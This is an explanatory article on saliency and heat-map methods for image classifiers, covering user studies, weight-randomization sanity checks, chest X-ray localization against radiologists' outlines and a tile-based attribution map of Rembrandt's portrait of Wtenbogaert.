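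Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the maps for a network's two most probable classes overlap, counting only cells above 20% of each map's maximum. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average overlap was 84.4% for CAM and 11.0% for a CAPE layer fitted to the same trained network. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 75.9% and 13.4%. CAPE clearly separates the maps of similar classes, but part of the effect comes from the exponential function, which exaggerates differences between cells. A low overlap alone therefore does not prove that the map marks the right places.

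CAPE did worse than CAM when the researchers reran the classifier on only the parts of each ImageNet picture that the map marked. The probability of the predicted class fell by 12.6% on average with CAM and by 17.5% with CAPE. According to the paper, CAPE's map leaves out the features the two breeds share, which the classifier also needs. A variant called μ-CAPE restores the shared regions, which reduces the drop to 12.7%, but its values no longer add up to the probability.

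The fitted version also lowers accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 74.42%. It chooses a different class from the original network for about 12% of the pictures, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using its maps to explain the original. Its probabilities are not calibrated either. Its average confidence on the validation pictures was 46.7%, far below its accuracy. A version trained from scratch had an average confidence of 6.8% and an accuracy of 74.64%. The 1.9-point gap between husky and malamute is exactly what this classifier computed, but it should not be read as a frequency.

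### Blood cells that experts could not sort

Viewers of a CAPE map must work out for themselves what a region contains and which of its properties mattered. This limitation is easier to overlook with dogs than with blood cells. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the method to images of monocytes, a type of white blood cell, from healthy people and from patients with chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia. Three haematologists who judged 153 single cells agreed with the bone marrow diagnosis in 59.5%, 49.7% and 48.4% of cases, which is close to guessing.

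An ordinary network reached an accuracy of 90.5%. This figure is not directly comparable with the experts' accuracy, because the network's diagnosis averages its predictions over all of a person's cells, and about 80% of the people in the collection were healthy. But the result suggests that the images contain some clue to the disease, and that the experts could not reliably identify it from single cells.

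The researchers say that anyone can tell whether a marked region is part of a dog, but nobody could judge these cells in the same way. They asked a haematologist to outline the nucleus and the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, in 220 images. They then trained a second network to outline both in the remaining images, and added up CAPE's contributions for each part. In the version trained from scratch, the area outside the cell supplied about 55% of the total and favoured "normal". The nucleus supplied about 18% and favoured leukaemia, but in the fitted version it favoured neither diagnosis.

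These totals are more useful to a haematologist than a coloured patch, but they do not show whether the size, shape or texture of the nucleus mattered, or whether the area outside the cell mattered because of its red blood cells or some difference in staining. That area is also the largest part of each image, so many small contributions there can add up to a large total. The paper proposes studying the nucleus and the red blood cells more closely next.

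### What people could do with the maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether a heat map helps people notice a network's mistakes. They showed 320 online participants photographs with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. One group saw only this information, while others also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. About half of the participants worked with everyday categories from ImageNet and half with the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs. Each participant answered 30 test questions.

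On unaltered ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted labels above a set confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.77%, so the maps helped. But one of the three kinds of heat map came from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. People who saw this map were also more accurate than the first program, by at least about 6 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from explaining the network.

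With dog breeds, the advantage disappeared. The program alone was right 81.14% of the time, and the groups shown only its confidence or a heat map all did worse; the paper gives 76.45% as the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of knowledge about breeds. Only the group shown similar training images was more accurate than the program, at 82.88%.

Similar images made people less accurate when the test included photographs with imperceptible changes designed to mislead the network. Across equal numbers of correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and altered dog photographs, people were right 61.71% of the time with the confidence alone, 60.56% with Grad-CAM and 57.20% with similar images. Only the drop with similar images was significant. These images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants accepted the wrong label, which suggests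 that an example helps only if the viewer can see how it differs from the photograph being judged.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM with three other kinds of explanation in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. In one task, participants saw a bird from the CUB dataset with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

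In another task, participants saw four maps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, and had to choose the map of the correct species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. On ImageNet, they chose correctly 51.2% of the time when the network was right, so the maps worked better on birds than on everyday objects.

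This seems to contradict the results for dog breeds, but participants did not need to know anything about birds. They could choose the map that looked most coherent, and Kim and colleagues suggest that maps for correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. When asked to pick the species the network had chosen, participants succeeded 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong. The maps gave them some idea of what the network had predicted, but almost no help in noticing its mistakes.

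*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. The criticism mainly concerns explanations that match image parts to training examples. The choice among four heat maps does not depend on such ratings.

### When a location is enough

The results for dog breeds suggest that marking a location in an image explains a decision only to someone who knows which feature at that location matters. For example, *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) notes that in the CUB collection, the most typical recorded attributes of two American birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, are identical. A birdwatching website says the grosbeak has a bigger, heavier beak, so the researchers marked the beak in the pictures of both species as the correct explanation. A birdwatcher who sees the mark will think of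 the beak's size, but someone else may think of its colour or the angle at which the bird holds it.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe this as a distinction between "where" and "what" in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Knowing that a network uses a dog's ears does not reveal whether it responds to pointed or round ears, or to a narrow or broad base. They tested how well maps helped people predict a network's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. They saw the maps only while studying. Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants, divided among eight groups.

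In the first task, the network had learned the shortcut of distinguishing huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families, chosen so that their outlines would not reveal the family. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round. The "unrelated map" marks conspicuous parts of the picture without using the network.

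| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both helped significantly with huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad and two other methods that work on single pixels also helped significantly with the leaves, but Grad-CAM's advantage there was not significant. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

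The husky and wolf result fits the argument well. The map highlighted the snow in the background instead of the animal. Viewers did not need to know how huskies and wolves differ to interpret it, because the network did not use those differences and anyone can recognise snow.

The leaves are a harder case because the maps improved participants' predictions, even though the participants were ordinary online workers and most presumably knew little botany. This rules out a strict version of the argument, in which the viewer must already know the difference. It is enough that the viewer can see the difference once a map marks the right place on several examples. The researchers had expected people to need features such as veins and leaf edges, which a map of single pixels can trace, while Grad-CAM marks only a coarse patch. But the effect was small, and a person can learn to predict the network's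 answers without being able to name the feature.

The results for the foxes support the argument, but not conclusively. Colin and colleagues compared the marked regions of the two classes using a computer measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the regions on the foxes looked very similar with every method. This is consistent with the argument, but the study covered only three pairs of classes. The researchers also chose the foxes because the network confused them so often, and half of the answers shown were wrong. The network may not have followed any rule simple enough for people to learn from fifteen pictures, in which case describing the right feature might not have helped either.

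A direct test would compare a map alone with the same map plus a name for the feature. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) is a step toward such a test. It showed mock-up explanations of bird photographs to 24 people of varying expertise. Participants could point at part of an explanation to see the name of the bird part, and use menus to change its attributes. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study examines how people use such information and cannot show what a real network relied on.

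Other recent work avoids or postpones the difficulty. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared four kinds of heat map in a user study and added a familiar category to each label, as in "Schipperke (Dog)", so that participants needed no expert knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer, but a map can then succeed just by showing them a dog. *SketchXplain* (2026) replaces heat maps with sketches, which could in principle show the shape of an ear as well as its position. Its trial with ten dog breeds included only a qualitative user study, and the researchers chose classes for features that were easy to identify and draw.

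## Chest X-rays: saliency maps tested against scrambled networks and radiologists

A radiologist can outline a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, so researchers can measure how well a saliency map matches the outline. They could not do this with the leukaemia cells, where experts did little better than guess. Researchers can also test saliency maps without an expert by scrambling the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and comparing the maps from before and after.

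### Maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps from Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the layer that computes the class scores towards the input, and redrew the maps after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so if its map for a photograph of a bird still looks like the original, the map cannot depend much on what the network had learned.

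Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This casts some doubt on the user study in which online workers used such maps to pick out the more accurate of two networks. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can depend on a network's architecture even if it does not depend on the weights. The two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had different architectures, so the workers may have been comparing those.

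In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but for a handwritten zero they still covered most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

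Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. This method averages the gradients over a series of pictures from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and the blank. After several steps of scrambling, the shape of the bird was still visible in the map, because the pixel values are part of the product whatever the gradients are. But the signs had become random, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. A viewer who sees only brightness, without the signs, would think little had changed.

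### Why some maps resemble edge drawings

Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single 3 by 3 pattern detector. The network sets the detector's negative outputs to zero (ReLU) and adds up the rest. The gradient of the total $\ell$ at a pixel is then

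$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

Here $w_{kl}$ are the detector's weights, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the detector's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit area, all nine neighbouring positions have the same $a$, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern of ones and zeros varies only near an edge.

A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the detector uses arbitrary weights, multiplying the left neighbour by 2, the pixel itself by −1 and the right neighbour by −3. On a row that drops from 9 to 1, its output is −18 in the bright part and −2 in the dark part, and ReLU turns both into zero. The output is positive only at the last bright pixel (6) and the first dark one (14). For the six pixels 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, the gradients are 0, 2, 1, −4, −3 and 0, so the map marks the edge even though nobody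 trained the detector to find edges.

This example uses plain gradients, which still pass the scrambling test because new weights change the values along each edge. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that found it partly reconstructs the input image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the test and found that, among the methods it tried, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling.

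A chest X-ray is full of edges, such as those of the ribs, collarbones and heart. A saliency map that traces these edges will look anatomically informed even if the network has learned nothing about lungs.

### Can the test itself mislead?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose. If a photograph shows one bird against a plain background, the maps of a trained and a scrambled network may both fall on the bird because the picture contains little else, so their similarity may be due to the picture as much as to the method. In experiments on simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the chosen tasks.

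Binder and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), object to the order of the scrambling. It starts at the top, so the lower layers are still trained for most of the test, and feature maps that had large values keep them. In the four-cell network from the cat and dog example, if we replace the class weights with random numbers, the class activation map will still be zero in the two empty cells and will almost certainly be non-zero on the two animals. A map of absolute values would correctly mark the same two places before and after, since those cells still supply the whole score. Passing the test also proves little by itself, because a map of fresh random noise changes every time and so would pass.

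The results also depend on how the maps are compared. Adebayo and colleagues also used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no common structure. On this measure, Grad-CAM appeared to be among the methods whose maps changed least, alongside the two that failed.

These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. They are a much weaker defense of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, at least for a user who wants to know what the network learned. The test has also led to new methods. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were scrambled, while a variant in which the classes compete lost much of that structure.

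### Eight methods on two X-ray collections

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the scrambling test and several others to chest X-rays. They used 10,675 X-rays from a collection on pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and 14,863 from a collection on pneumonia. Experts had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around the areas of pneumonia. The researchers trained CNNs to predict whether the disease was present, without giving them its location, and then made maps with eight methods.

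To measure how well a map located the disease, the researchers treated each pixel's brightness on the map as a guess that the pixel was diseased. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is marked. Both depend on how bright a pixel must be to count as marked, so the researchers plotted precision against recall for all brightness thresholds and reported the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

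They also averaged all the experts' outlines in the training and validation data. This gives one blurred shape that is the same for every patient, regardless of the X-ray. The average outline scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, did significantly better, with 0.224 and 0.519. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but marks whole regions instead of single pixels. Networks trained on the experts' markings to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

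XRAI nevertheless failed the scrambling test on both collections. Its maps located the disease better with a trained network than with a random one, so the weights made some difference, but much of the maps' appearance seems to come from the X-ray itself. SmoothGrad's maps of the pneumonia X-rays, by contrast, matched the experts' boxes better with a random network than with the trained one.

The table compares the scrambling results for X-rays with those for photographs.

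| Method | Photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed every time. The reversal for Guided Backpropagation may come from the passing threshold. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the network changed its maps, as measured by SSIM, at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do, so maps of different patients may already be similar, which would make the threshold easier to meet. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the measure and the images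 used to test it.

The researchers also trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-ray. For pneumothorax, the SSIM between the maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. Arun and colleagues concede that two classifiers need not have the same explanation, and the two networks may have learned to use different features. But if a hospital installs a retrained version of the software, a doctor there could see quite different maps with the same diagnosis.

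### Radiologists as the standard

Two radiologists might outline the same finding differently, so Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well radiologists' outlines match one another. They also compared seven saliency methods on several network architectures, using X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. They scored the maps by intersection over union and by hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

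Grad-CAM generally located the disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same radiologists' markings to test two classifiers of their own, a CNN (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from another hospital, the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. On 520 findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for the CNN and 38.1% for the transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

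The CNN's hit rate varied widely between findings. It was 96.4% for an enlarged heart on the NIH X-rays and 5.3% for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi.

Small findings are hard to localize partly because the map's grid is coarse. For an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels, the CNN's last feature maps have 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. If a nodule is 16 pixels wide and lies within one cell, a map that marks exactly that cell covers four times the nodule's area, and the intersection over union is only 25%. A thin strip of thickened pleura has the same problem along its whole length.

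The heart, in contrast, is large and sits in nearly the same place in every patient, so even a fixed shape in the middle of the picture would often hit it, much as the average outline did well for pneumonia. The high hit rate also does not show how the network recognised the disease. Doctors identify an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and a bright patch over the heart does not show whether the network measured anything similar.

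### Two explanations for a poor match

A map may miss the disease because it misrepresents the network's calculation, or because it accurately shows that the network relied on something else. The score is equally low in both cases, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish between them.

Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert through the chest wall to drain the air from a pneumothorax. A tube in an X-ray is therefore a strong hint that the patient has, or recently had, a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the expert's outline. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful map will mark the tube and score badly, while a map that happens to cover the trapped air will score well and mislead its reader. To check whether the network used the tube, someone could erase it from the image, run the network again and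 see whether the probability of pneumothorax drops sharply.

DenseNet-121 has the form that CAM requires, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients cannot explain the many misses in the CNN's maps. They may come from the coarse grid, from grid cells that depend on pixels outside their own squares, or from a network that relied on other evidence. In some cases, the network had missed the disease, so its map would not be expected to mark it. On the Stanford X-rays, the maps' hit rate was 68.7% for findings that the CNN had reported, compared with 54.1% for all findings with an outline.

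No such guarantee exists for the transformer, and its hit rate was lower for the findings it had reported (15.1%) than for all findings (36.8%). Here the map is more likely to be at fault. Grad-CAM's results also agreed poorly with those of two other methods that Chapagai and colleagues tried on the transformer, though those two agreed fairly well with each other. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) describes a pneumothorax study in which maps based on a transformer's attention matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM did, and physicians rated them higher.

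Another approach is to build a network whose map needs no separate calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray classifier that works on patches of the image, which also serve to explain its decisions. The paper tests it using the same radiologists' outlines and compares it with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary CNN.

### Shortcuts that a map revealed

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported CNNs that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In many of the training sets, all the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from one source and the rest from elsewhere. A network could score well by recognising the source from cues such as the patient's position or the way a hospital labels its images.

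DeGrave, Janizek and their colleagues at the University of Washington tested such networks on X-rays from outside the training collections. The networks' accuracy fell by half, according to the university's Allen School (2021). The drop suggested that the networks relied on a shortcut, and saliency maps helped identify it. Some maps marked medically relevant areas such as the lungs, while others marked features unrelated to the disease, such as text or arrows.

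The researchers also used generative networks to transform the images and edited some X-rays by hand, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. These steps can show whether a feature marked on a map changes the classifier's answer. In the doctors and nurses example, too, a map suggested an explanation and further checks supported it. The COVID-19 researchers also had a reason to look for a shortcut before they drew any maps, and once they looked, they could easily recognise an arrow or a piece of text as irrelevant.

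### Shortcuts that a map can miss

Users often want the opposite assurance, that a network doesn't rely on shortcuts. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averages the Grad-CAM maps of two batches of 200 chest X-rays. The average was brightest over the lungs, and the paper concludes that the model did not rely on shortcuts near the image borders. The average makes it unlikely that the network depended on a border marker in most of the X-rays, but it would barely show a marker that appears in only a few of them or in a different place each time. Brightness over the lungs also doesn't rule out shortcuts located there, such as chest tubes.

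Other evidence has no specific location in the image. Arun and colleagues mention X-rays taken with portable machines, often because the patient was too ill to go to the radiology department, which may be associated with pneumonia. If these images differ in overall contrast or sharpness, the evidence is spread across the whole image, and the saliency map of a network that relies on it may still show a bright patch over the lungs.

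In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a network's shortcuts to a user who does not know what to look for. They added artificial shortcuts to the training images so that they knew what the networks relied on. Saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was not a visible object, as with a blurred background. The maps also sometimes appeared to show a shortcut in networks that did not use one. A map with no sign of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a network is sound, and any apparent shortcut needs checking.

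### Can a map warn of a wrong finding?

In a hospital, a doctor usually sees one X-ray with one prediction and one map, and wants to know whether to believe the prediction. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They found that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the expected region and that image artefacts visibly affected 9%. All 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review cannot show whether maps for wrong predictions would have looked worse.

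Chapagai and colleagues examined this with 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and the two hospitals in Hanoi. Each of their networks made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and the location, so a warning would have been useful.

They summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 93% of the brightness, the enrichment is 1.55. A map with its brightness spread evenly over the image would have an enrichment of 1. The CNN's maps typically had values between 1.55 and 1.67, whether its findings were right or wrong.

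To test whether enrichment could warn of wrong findings, the researchers calculated how often a correct finding had higher enrichment than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On the NIH X-rays, enrichment gave 48.4% for the CNN and 52.4% for the transformer. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeded the decision threshold, did better, with 64.6% and 66.0%. Adding enrichment to two measures of confidence, in a formula fitted on NIH patients, made almost no difference. The results rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point.

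For the CNN, the combination made the results worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more of the map on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the formula treated enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such findings were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings. They add that the NIH labels, which a program extracted from written reports, contain errors, so some findings counted as wrong there were probably real.

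In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that the CNN reported were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

Both networks' maps had passed the scrambling test. After the researchers scrambled only the final layer, the average correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for the CNN and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but that didn't make them useful for spotting errors. A network that wrongly reports pneumonia usually does so because it responds to part of the lung as if it showed pneumonia, and that part lies inside the chest, just as real pneumonia would. To recognise the mistake, a doctor would need to know what the network had responded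 to there.

A radiologist may still notice things in a map that enrichment does not capture, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with readers. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports such a test on CT scans, with far more favourable results. On 912 CT images, its Grad-CAM maps had an average intersection over union of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of the tumours, and the few misses were mostly very small or faint nodules. Three radiologists judged the scans first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the reading with maps always came second, some of the gain may come from having seen the scans before. Showing half of the scans with the map first would have separated the two effects.

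## Rembrandt's portrait of Wtenbogaert: a probability map built from tiles

An art historian can outline a hand in a portrait that Rembrandt may not have painted, much as a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung, and a researcher can compare the outline with the classifier's map. The art historian's opinion is harder to confirm because usually no document records who painted which part.

Rembrandt's portrait of Johannes Wtenbogaert is dated 1633 and measures 130 by 103 cm. The Rijksmuseum's *Johannes Wtenbogaert* describes a 76-year-old preacher with gloves in his right hand and his left hand on his chest. An open book stands against the wall, with a broad-brimmed black hat in front of it. The museum lists Rembrandt as the only painter, but Ernst van de Wetering, a leading Rembrandt scholar, attributed the portrait to "Rembrandt and workshop". Rembrandt had about 100 pupils, who learned by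 copying him, so the differences between his portraits and theirs are subtle.

### From tiles to a coloured map

Steven Frank, an attorney, and Andrea Frank, a curator of art images, trained a CNN to distinguish Rembrandt's portraits from those of his pupils, imitators and contemporaries. Frank and Frank (2019), in *Salient Slices*, described how the network classifies a painting, and their later paper on Dutch masters added the coloured map. The procedure has six steps:

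1. Rescale each photograph so that every painting has the same number of pixels per centimetre of canvas, 26.81 for Rembrandt.
2. Cut the picture into overlapping square tiles. For Rembrandt these are 450 pixels wide, or about 17 cm of canvas.
3. Keep only the tiles whose image entropy is at least that of the whole picture.
4. Have the network give each remaining tile a probability that Rembrandt painted it.
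5. Give each pixel the average probability of all the remaining tiles that contain it.
6. Colour the pixel red from 0.65 upwards, gold from 0.5 to 0.65, green between 0.35 and 0.5, and blue at 0.35 or below. Pixels that lie in no remaining tile stay grey.

Image entropy, in step 3, measures how varied the pixel values are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with the value *k*, from 0 to 255. A tile with a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0. A tile with half its pixels black and half white has an entropy of 1, and a tile in which all 256 values are equally common has the maximum entropy of 8. The formula ignores where the pixels are, so a checkerboard has the same entropy as a tile with one black half and one white half. A smooth gradient from black to white can reach 8, although most people would call it plain.

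Entropy is therefore only a rough measure of visual interest, but it works well on portraits, where the tiles that pass tend to contain faces, hands and elaborate clothes. The network classified 71% of the Rembrandt test paintings correctly with randomly chosen tiles and 100% with tiles chosen by entropy.

On average, fewer than 15% of the Rembrandt tiles pass. In the portrait of Wtenbogaert, much of the dark cloak and the background fails, so the map leaves it grey. This makes the map less useful for finding a second painter's work, since artists have traditionally left simple passages like these to their assistants. The overall probability also excludes these areas because it is the average over the remaining tiles.

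### Why colours spill over

Step 5 determines how the map looks. Let $T(x)$ be the set of remaining tiles that contain pixel *x*, let $|T(x)|$ be their number, and let $p_t$ be the probability the network gives to tile *t*. The value of the pixel on the map is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{t \in T(x)} p_t$$

The Franks overlapped their Rembrandt tiles by 92%, the same figure Frank gives for his maps of tissue slides. If neighbouring tiles overlap by that much both horizontally and vertically, each tile starts 36 pixels, or 8% of a tile's width, after the previous one. A pixel well inside the picture then falls within 12 or 13 tile positions in each direction, or about 156 tiles altogether, before the entropy test removes most of them.

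If half of the tiles covering a pixel have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the pixel shows the average, 0.5, and is coloured gold, which marks a moderately likely Rembrandt. The pixel would look the same if every tile had a probability of 0.5.

Averaging also spreads the map's colours from one part of a painting into the next. Suppose that every tile touching a hand gets 0.1, every other tile gets 0.9, and the hand has a straight upper edge. Almost every tile that contains a pixel just above this edge also touches the hand, so the pixel is deep blue. The average rises to 0.34 (still blue) at 5 cm above the hand, 0.43 (green) at 7 cm and 0.58 (gold) at 10 cm. The map is clearly red only at 14 cm, where the average is 0.77. This colouring comes entirely from the hand and the size of the tiles, not from the paint above the hand.

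Discarding tiles can make the spillover worse. At 10 cm, about 63 of the 156 tiles touch the hand and 93 do not. If 70 of those 93 show mostly plain cloak and are discarded because they fail the entropy test, the tiles that touch the hand outnumber the rest. The average then falls from 0.58 to 0.31, and the pixel turns from gold to blue.

Smaller tiles would reduce the spillover and give a finer map. But Frank warns that a fine map's apparent precision can be very misleading if the network is mediocre, and for Rembrandt the network does much worse with small tiles.

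### The face, the hand and the hat

For the portrait of Wtenbogaert, Frank and Frank report an overall probability of 0.57, just enough to classify it as a Rembrandt. On the map, the network attributes the face, part of the collar and most of the open book to Rembrandt, and the rest of the collar and the lower part of the book to someone else. The hand on the chest is dark blue, the colour that counts most strongly against Rembrandt.

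Van de Wetering had reached the same conclusion about the hands by looking at the painting. He considered them weak and inferred that Rembrandt had left them to an assistant after the sitter had gone. The sitting lasted no more than a day, and van de Wetering thought Wtenbogaert probably left his intricate collar behind so Rembrandt could paint it later. Europeana's *Portrait of Johannes Wtenbogaert*, which reproduces a text by the Rijksmuseum, also describes the face as more realistically modelled than the hands and suggests that a pupil may have painted them. These two opinions may not be independent, but neither relied on the network.

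The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only one hand in one painting. A tile 17 cm wide can include a cuff and some cloak as well as the hand, so the low probability may not come from the hand alone.

The collar is harder to interpret. Frank and Frank think the blue there is more likely an artefact of the tile size than a pupil's attempt at the lace. The network examined none of the plain cloak between the hand and the collar, so the hand's tiles may have had too much influence on the collar's lower edge.

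The parts of the hat that passed the entropy test are all dark blue too, and Frank and Frank suspect that the hat's colour spilled onto the book. The hat is simple and a little awkwardly placed, so Rembrandt may have left it to someone else, or someone may have added it later. They also list other explanations for a blue area. Rembrandt may have painted it in an unusual style absent from the training pictures, a restorer may have reworked it, or someone may have retouched the photograph to remove glare. The network may also be wrong.

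We don't know how often the network is wrong about a region. The 100% accuracy refers to whole paintings, and averaging many tiles can hide many mistakes. At an overlap of 50%, a painting in the Rembrandt study had 29 usable tiles on average. If the network were right about each tile only 70% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the majority of 29 tiles would still be right for about 99% of paintings, even though 30% of the tiles would be on the wrong side of 0.5. Real tiles overlap and their errors are correlated, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a network can classify paintings almost perfectly and still produce unreliable maps.

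The 100% accuracy is probably too high. The test set contained only about 25 portraits, and the Franks used those same portraits to choose the best of the versions of the network they had saved after each round of training. When they divided their 76 portraits into training and test sets in four different ways, accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%.

### A Grad-CAM map of the same face

Frank and Frank also made a Grad-CAM map of the tile with Wtenbogaert's face. It marked the brightest parts of the painting. They call this unexciting, because the bright parts are also the most varied and so naturally contribute more to the classification. They doubt that the lighting itself determined the classification, since the network classified many portraits with similar lighting differently. Lighting alone is therefore not enough, though it could still matter in combination with something else. They conclude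 that Grad-CAM can show "where a CNN looks" but not what it detects there.

The probability map covers the whole painting, while the Grad-CAM map covers only one tile. But the probability map gives each tile a single number, so it cannot show whether the eyes, the beard or the shadow on the cheek mattered within the face, where Grad-CAM gives more detail. The probability map is more useful for judging whether an assistant worked on the portrait, because it can show evidence against Rembrandt's authorship, which an ordinary Grad-CAM map leaves out.

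Neither map shows what is wrong with the hand, whereas Van de Wetering could point to weaknesses in its execution that another art historian can look for and dispute.

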